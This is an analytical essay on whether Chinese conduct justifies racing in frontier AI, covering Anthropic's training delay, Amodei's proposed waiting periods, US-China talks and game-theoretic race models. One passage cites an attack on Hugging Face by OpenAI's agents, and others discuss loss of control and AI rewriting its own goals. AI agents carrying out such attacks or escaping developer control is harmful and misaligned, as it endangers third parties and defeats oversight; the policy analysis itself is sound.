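In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) maintains that stopping or pausing AI is infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But this time he also announced a delay. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January 2027. It wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour follows its developers' intentions. If those improvements were not good enough by January, it would wait longer, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) ("Anthropic delays pretraining of its next AI model by more than six weeks; CEO proposes five principles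 for regulation").

The company is also testing a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. During that time, researchers can study the model and, once they have checked it, use it for safety work. Amodei wants a law that would set the waiting period at about 60 to 90 days and let the authorities extend it.

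His other four principles for legislation would require:

- risk assessments before companies begin training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before they release it
- tests and audits by the government or approved outsiders, with power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks
- independent evaluators inside each company
- safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities

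As Mynavi News summarises them, none of the five principles is conditional on China adopting a similar rule.

In September, Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert, predicted in Global Times that no company would slow down. Anthropic's delay is weak evidence against his prediction, because it is short, smaller research projects continued, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company would have been ready to start in November. Still, Anthropic accepted some competitive disadvantage without a promise from Beijing or OpenAI. Altman also published an essay on 30 November. Both men reported that they had recently developed new models more slowly, and Altman added that this had caused OpenAI to lose ground to competitors, according to The Free Press Journal.

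Several senior Chinese experts responded to calls to slow frontier AI in early December, at a forum in Hong Kong that Tsinghua University helped organise. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. The Free Press Journal reported both remarks, citing the *South China Morning Post*.

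Gong nevertheless called for mandatory incident reporting. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not prevented innovation. The comparison also helps his opponents, because aviation authorities can ground an aircraft and refuse to certify a new one until its maker proves it safe. A similar rule for AI would be stricter than a 14-day wait.

As an exception, Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's brake applies instead to systems that help design their successors, but both men worry about AI changing in ways its developers did not choose. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* ("Chinese experts opposed OpenAI's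 and Anthropic's call to slow AI") reports that he also said recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry. The speakers at the forum therefore shared much of Amodei's view of the risks, but rejected his call for a general slowdown.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Those talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement. Both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents after Xi visited Washington in September.

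The dialogue was due to begin in November. By early December the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the November summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Officials may have been meeting privately, but neither government had published a list of incidents it must report. Gong told the Hong Kong forum that the two sides first needed to agree on what an AI accident is.

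Institutional gaps add to the problem of mistrust. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September summit, argues that neither government has an institution with both the expertise to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has the most expertise, but it cannot block a release, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. In China, responsibility is divided among the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army, and none has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks. If American officials reported an alarming test result, it is unclear who in Beijing could check it or who could order a company to respond.

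Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce a flexible mix of arrangements rather than a single treaty. These could include exchanges between technical experts, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. In the most optimistic scenario, the two sides might also address recursive self-improvement and loss of control. Asia Society suggests starting with the misuse of AI for biological or nuclear weapons, since neither government wants terrorists or other states to acquire such weapons. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for such risks since 2024. Amodei's first level of coordination, a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, overlaps with Asia Society's proposal in the area where agreement would require the fewest concessions from each side.

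### Is China racing?

In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that the race to AGI was largely between American companies, which used fear of China to justify it. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. China's leadership, they added, had not made AGI a national goal and wanted AI mainly to raise productivity across the economy.

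In 2026, Transformer reported that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the five-year plan published that March says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government had not pooled the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state attempt at AGI would probably require. Zhipu had raised a total of about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Transformer's writer has co-authored work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so their assessments are not independent, but readers can check the plans and the sums.

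Chinese companies are nonetheless competing hard at the frontier. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025), and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have stated similar ambitions. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the overall performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. American government tests have found wider gaps, particularly in cyberattacks, so the true gap is probably larger, but even a developer eight months behind is a serious competitor.

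Official thinking may also have changed since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote. In September 2026 a Chinese standards committee warned that AI had begun to improve itself, which is hard to reconcile with the view that very powerful AI is far off.

The evidence therefore supports Ó hÉigeartaigh about the Chinese state and his opponents about Chinese companies. The companies matter more to the China argument, because if American developers stopped for two years, Alibaba and DeepSeek might overtake them without any national plan to build superintelligence. The lack of such a plan is a good reply to the separate claim that Beijing is about to start a crash programme and America must start one first.

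That claim depends on what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI will eventually do AI research by itself, so a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. The leader could then develop weapons that defeat everyone else's defences. Someone who believes this has a reason to race against any capable rival, however well it behaves. But the doctrine also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why America should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant. He agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated".

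Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether deregulation would help a country win an AI race, leaving aside whether there is one. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would, and says this belief requires three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that safety rules slow innovation significantly, and that going faster makes a country more secure. He disputes the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that gives up safety rules gains only a brief advantage.

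This is a strong objection to permanent deregulation, but the same figures can support the other side, because a country with a lead of only a few months loses it sooner if it slows down. Abiri's case against the second assumption relies heavily on studies of environmental regulation, and it is unclear how well they apply to a rule that deliberately delays training. His third point is more persuasive, because a dangerous model can harm the country that built it, and its capabilities tend to spread to rivals and criminals.

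The title *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes US policy in 2025 better than Chinese policy in 2026, when China was adding binding rules on AI companions and ethics review. American rhetoric may still have weakened the case for safety in China. The China specialist Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails.

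### Breaches or capability

Few of the Americans in this debate cite a norm that China has broken. In their reported remarks of September 2026, Trump, Johnson and Bessent all talked about staying ahead. The 2021 commission pointed to China's plans, resources and progress. Zuckerberg complained in 2018 that Chinese companies worked under different rules, not that they broke any.

The distinction matters because different evidence bears on each argument. If China's bad conduct were the reason to race, better conduct would be a reason to stop, and it would be worth finding out whether Chinese companies test their models. The argument from capability doesn't depend on conduct, because China could publish exemplary safety frameworks and still have models good enough to frighten Washington. America would also have no reason to hurry if its rival broke every norm but was ten years behind.

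Amodei's third argument concerns China's form of government. In January 2026 he described China as an autocracy that is second only to the United States in AI and operates a "high-tech surveillance state", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic likewise argues in a policy paper that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. China's past conduct is relevant to this argument because the surveillance of Uyghurs is evidence of how Chinese authorities might use more powerful systems. It is much weaker evidence of whether Chinese developers would train a model carelessly.

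Anthropic has also accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models without permission, and has reported attempts by users linked to Beijing to misuse Claude. China's Foreign Ministry said it was not familiar with the details of the misuse report and objected to what it called smears against China. If the accusations are true, they are evidence of bad faith towards American companies, but not of a broken promise to limit AI development, because China has made no such promise.

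China's record of compliance would matter most if the two governments reached an agreement. One example, from the Trivium podcast, concerns the new incident channel. If an AI system caused a major security incident in China, the country's handling of COVID-19 suggests that Beijing would withhold information about it. This argument does start from China's conduct under a norm, and it is a reason to design the channel so that it does not depend on voluntary disclosure.

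## Does Chinese non-compliance justify giving up restraint?

Distrust of China's promises is a reason to design any agreement carefully. Turning it into a reason for the West to give up its own restraint takes several more steps. Written out in full, the China argument has five premises:

1. China will not hold back from the technology.
2. A country that holds back while China does not will fall behind.
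3. Falling behind would harm that country more than the dangers of the technology itself.
4. Nothing that country does, alone or by agreement, would lead China to hold back.
5. The country has no duty to hold back regardless of what others do.

The conclusion follows only if all five are true of the same technology. China's record on norms is evidence that China will not hold back and that agreements with it are useless, but it doesn't show how much a country would lose by falling behind.

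The forecast that China will go ahead regardless is more plausible for some technologies than for others. It is wrong about heritable editing as state policy, because China has made implanting an edited embryo a crime and imprisoned the one scientist known to have done it. No Chinese official has proposed slowing frontier AI, so the forecast is reasonable there, although China would not be breaking any norm by continuing.

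### Two games

Suppose a government must choose between restraint and racing without knowing what China will choose. The table gives the value of each outcome to that government in two versions of the problem.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a Western government does better by racing whatever China does. It scores 4 rather than 3 if China holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if China races. Both sides therefore race and score 2 each, although each would score 3 if both held back. Better conduct by China would not change the government's choice, because a restrained rival is easier to beat.

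In the assurance game, the government would rather hold back with China than race ahead of it, perhaps because it fears the technology itself. Let p be the probability that China holds back. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 2/3.

News of a Chinese breach matters in this game if it pushes p below two-thirds. A government might start with p at 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1, and then learn that Beijing has secretly broken a promise about the same technology. If it considers such a breach twice as likely from a China that would race as from one that would hold back, the odds fall to 3 to 2, or 60 per cent, and the government should race. If the breach was a hospital committee approving a bad protocol, it might be only 1.1 times as likely from a China that would race, so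 p would fall only to 73 per cent and restraint would still be the better choice.

A government can lose by estimating p too high or too low. If p is really 80 per cent, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, but a government that puts p at 50 per cent will expect 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it will race. A government that puts p at 80 per cent when it is really 50 will hold back and lose 0.5 on average.

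Much of the dispute about AI is over which game describes it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the prisoner's dilemma numbers above to illustrate the view it opposes, that a country should race to AGI. After arguing that a race is more dangerous and victory less complete than supporters of racing think, the paper lowers the value of racing alone to 3 and of a mutual race to 1, and concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in a narrow sense, because restraint is now worth 3p and racing 2p + 1, so the two are equal if China is certain to hold back (p = 1) and racing is better in every other case. The paper warns against reading much into the exact figures and also argues that cooperation has benefits of its own. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint to 4, restraint would be the better choice whenever China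 was more likely than not to hold back.

### Why careful teams might still race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how teams that all want safe AI could still take large risks. Its model has n teams. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

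Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the cut also makes disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams cut safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, they keep total safety.

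With two teams, enmity e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous if every team knows every other team's capability. The leader then sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e. Two teams are often close in capability, so with e and µ at 1, the average risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

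The model can support opposite policies towards China. A leader takes more care when its lead is bigger, which favours controls on chip exports. It also takes more care when it minds losing less, which favours diplomacy. Export controls may work against this by increasing enmity. The model does not include compliance with norms. Even honest teams would race if they were close together and hated losing, and several American companies could race in the same way without any Chinese competitor.

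The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or e. In the model, every team has the same enmity towards every other, only the winner's precautions matter, and teams choose their level of safety once instead of watching each other over years. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some of these simplifications. They also assume that a team loses no more from a disaster than it would have gained from success, which is implausible if the disaster might end civilisation.

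Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption. Two countries choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader is and how much the winner gains:

- Both race if they are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe.
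- Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough.
- Each is willing to pause, but only if it trusts the other to do the same, as in the assurance game.
- The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and fears catastrophe, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

In this model, the leader in the last case is acting in its own interest, though supporters of the China argument would call it naive. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their sympathies don't affect its more general point that a selfish government has a reason to stop if a catastrophe would be bad enough.

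### Dangers that fall on the builder

A country is better off holding back, whatever China does, if racing would add more expected harm at home than advantage. Suppose an experiment to make a virus more contagious has a research value of 1 unit and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an outbreak that would do the country 5,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 5 units, so the country should not do the experiment. A Chinese laboratory doing the same work would change neither the research value nor the expected harm. This reasoning supports the American ban on the riskiest gain-of-function research and the rules that protect patients in American drug trials.

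Abiri applies similar reasoning to testing AI models and checking who orders DNA, both of which help keep small groups from getting biological weapons.

Loss of control over a superintelligent AI is a harder case, because a disaster in one country could spread to all the others. If an American and a Chinese project each carried an independent 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.85², or about 28 per cent. An American pause would then cut the risk by about 13 percentage points, even if China carried on. But if only the first superintelligence matters, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an American pause would let China build it first and would not reduce the risk. The risk would rise if Chinese developers were less careful than American ones.

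Evidence about Chinese safety practice supports the China argument most strongly if the outcome depends on who develops the technology first. In that case, the thin safety frameworks of Chinese companies are a reason to want an American company to lead. But that reason holds only if the American company stays more careful than its Chinese rivals, so dropping its precautions to win would defeat the purpose.

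Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the dangers can arise at many stages of development, not only when the first superintelligence appears. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports their argument, since it came well before anyone had built a superintelligence and a Chinese pause would not have prevented it. However, they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, but that situation worries supporters of racing most.

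A country can also reduce the shared danger on its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so whoever finds a better way to control AI has a reason to share it. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

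### How long the lead would last

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026, which gives a rough idea of how long American developers could stop alone before losing their lead. If both countries' paces are measured as multiples of the recent American pace, the lead lasts for eight months divided by the Chinese pace minus the American pace.

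| American pace | Chinese pace | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pause) | 1 | 8 months |
| 0 | 1.25 | About 6 months |
| 0 | 0.5 | 16 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | It does not shrink |

Chinese AI progress might well slow during an American pause, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to distil, fewer published methods to copy and less evidence of which approaches are worth trying. A developer that could only copy would reach the level of the last American model after eight months and then stop advancing. In that case America would lose its lead, but China would not overtake it. Chinese companies also do original research, though, so they would probably slow down rather than stop.

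The eight-month figure is uncertain. It describes one AI model, and the gap varies by skill. It also compares released models, while companies may have better ones in-house. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of rivals who share a risk of disaster, includes this delay between a company building a system and others seeing it. The real American lead could be longer than eight months if American companies are holding back more than Chinese ones, or shorter if they are holding back less.

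On these figures, the lead is long enough to allow short delays. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run by roughly six to eight weeks would use up less than a quarter of an eight-month lead. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days per frontier model. If a company built two such models a year and made no progress while it waited, it would lose four to six months a year, and the lead would last 16 to 24 months. The actual loss would be smaller, because the rule would stop a company only from using the new model to build a more capable one. A pause of several years would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down.

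Theft could end the lead much faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level cybersecurity scale on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, but keeping out the best-equipped state hackers requires level five. A company that delays training to protect its models, as Anthropic partly did, may therefore preserve more of its lead than it loses through the delay.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America should race to get well ahead in AI so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead for safety work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current American government would use its lead that way. The argument also includes no date for switching from racing to caution, and a government that feared China at the start would probably still fear it when the time came to switch.

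### Nixon's decision and the Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited American research to defence and had the military destroy its stocks. He did so more than two years before countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention and without waiting for a Soviet promise. The United States expected to lose little by giving up biological weapons. Officials thought the weapons were slow and hard to control, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. American research might also have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

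The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had just hidden their programme better. Nixon's restraint was real, but it did not reassure them because they had no way to check it.

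Even so, the cheating did the United States relatively little harm. There is no record of a Soviet biological attack on Americans. The known victims were Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom died in 1979 after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to dismantle an anthrax factory in Kazakhstan and to give former weapons scientists peaceful work. It had also faced a serious risk without knowing its full extent, because the Soviet Union could have used these weapons in a major war. But an American stock of anthrax would have done little to protect anyone from smallpox. Vaccines and disease surveillance would have helped more, and Nixon's policy allowed both.

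The Soviet biological weapons programme is evidence that restraint need not be disastrous when a rival cheats, but also that a good example may not persuade the rival to follow it. The comparison with AI is limited because AI is much more useful to armies and companies than biological weapons were, and nuclear weapons cannot deter commercial competition.

Restraint can do more than set an example if China can see it and responds. Suppose China would hold back with probability a if America held back first, and with probability b if America raced. With the assurance game's payoffs, American restraint is better when 4a > 2 + b. If b is 0.1, a must be above about 0.53. Even with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, restraint is better when 3a > 2 + 2b, or when a is above about 0.73 for the same b. Someone who says that China will race anyway is claiming that a is low. China's past breaches are only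 indirect evidence of that, because most were not responses to American actions.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an American race would make a Chinese one more likely by persuading Beijing that it had to compete. This is plausible, but they offer more reasoning than evidence for it. They also consider a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that governments deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. That might slow everyone down for a while, but if cyberattacks stopped working, governments would have to threaten missile strikes, and a government might hit a data centre by mistake.

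### What inspectors could check

Hardware is the easiest part of AI to check. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips and a huge amount of electricity, so satellite images, power use and chip sales can reveal large data centres. Inspectors could then compare the chips at a site with those the owner declared.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Researchers have proposed chips that save occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could repeat a small part of the training and check it against the developer's account. Outside evaluators could also test finished models for agreed dangers. Neither method would detect a better algorithm that a company had kept secret. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, so checks on data centres would become less useful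 over time.

Biological weapons require much less equipment, and most of it has ordinary uses. Inspectors could check whether a laboratory's staff, animals and supplies match its declared work, and test samples for traces of undeclared pathogens. Large fermenters with no commercial product would be suspicious, as would machines for filling munitions. But a small research project would be easy to hide or clean up before a visit.

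Inspectors can also investigate unusual outbreaks, if the government lets them in. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat. In 1992, 13 years after the outbreak, Russia allowed an American-led team to study it. The team found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant, which was strong evidence of a leak.

Checks do not have to be perfect if they detect cheating before it gives the cheater an advantage. If monitors had a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret training project, they would have an 83 per cent chance of finding it within eight months. If the leader were only one month ahead, they would probably find it too late. A lead therefore makes both a pause and an agreement safer, because it gives the leader time to respond to cheating.

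Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, which might count against inspections. But in a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. A permanent race can be sustained if that risk is low, but not if it is high enough. The results differ partly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can observe and respond to each other, while the teams in the older model make a single choice. Inspectors should therefore confirm that a rival is keeping to the agreed limit while revealing as little as possible about how close it is to overtaking.

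### What people say when they hear about a rival

Public support for restraint can also depend on what people hear about rivals. In *How not to measure the public conscience*, Carpenter (2016) recalls her 2013 survey, in which most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) describes survey experiments in which he gave respondents different information about the weapons. He also found opposition at first, but support rose when he presented the weapons as more effective or as a way to protect American troops.

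Rivals' conduct seems to matter as well. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz as saying that moral qualms "go away" if adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology. His convenience sample does not represent the whole population, and neither account gives the size of the effect. The result also concerns what rivals are building, not whether they have broken a rule.

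Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that complicates this finding. Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues told some people that the enemy was a terrorist group and others that it was an aggressive state, but this made no significant difference to support for using autonomous weapons. Information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries, though Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

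Americans appear to favour restraint on civilian AI. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable. But none of this research compared people who heard that China was keeping an AI rule with people who heard that it was breaking one. Politicians who assume voters would abandon restraint if China broke a rule may be right, but the closest evidence is a ten-year-old study of weapons.

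### Limits that hold whatever others do

Some duties do not depend on a rival's conduct. A surgeon who takes an organ from a prisoner wrongs that prisoner, even if surgeons in another country do the same. She owes the duty to the prisoner, so other surgeons' violations do not release her from it. Similarly, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach by one country can allow others to suspend a treaty, but not the parts of humanitarian treaties that protect people, such as the rules against mistreating prisoners of war.

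The usual reply is that a government also has a duty to protect its own citizens. If keeping a moral limit allowed a brutal rival to dominate the world, far more people might suffer than the limit protected, and the leaders who kept it would share the blame.

This is a serious reply, but it applies only where crossing the limit would help prevent the disaster. Taking organs without consent or implanting edited embryos in the United States would not protect anyone from China. The reply is stronger for autonomous weapons, because an army that waits for a human to approve every shot might lose to one that does not. Even then, it would justify only a faster weapon, which would still have to be able to tell soldiers from civilians.

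Slowing frontier AI is less like a duty to a particular person. Developers impose a risk on billions of people who never consented to it, and a Chinese company's recklessness does not change that. But an American pause would do little for those people if they still faced the same risk from China, so the moral case for a pause depends largely on whether it would lower the total risk. The moral case for racing is harder to make than the selfish one, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, because its supporters have to show that an American victory would be much better for the whole world, including people in neither country.
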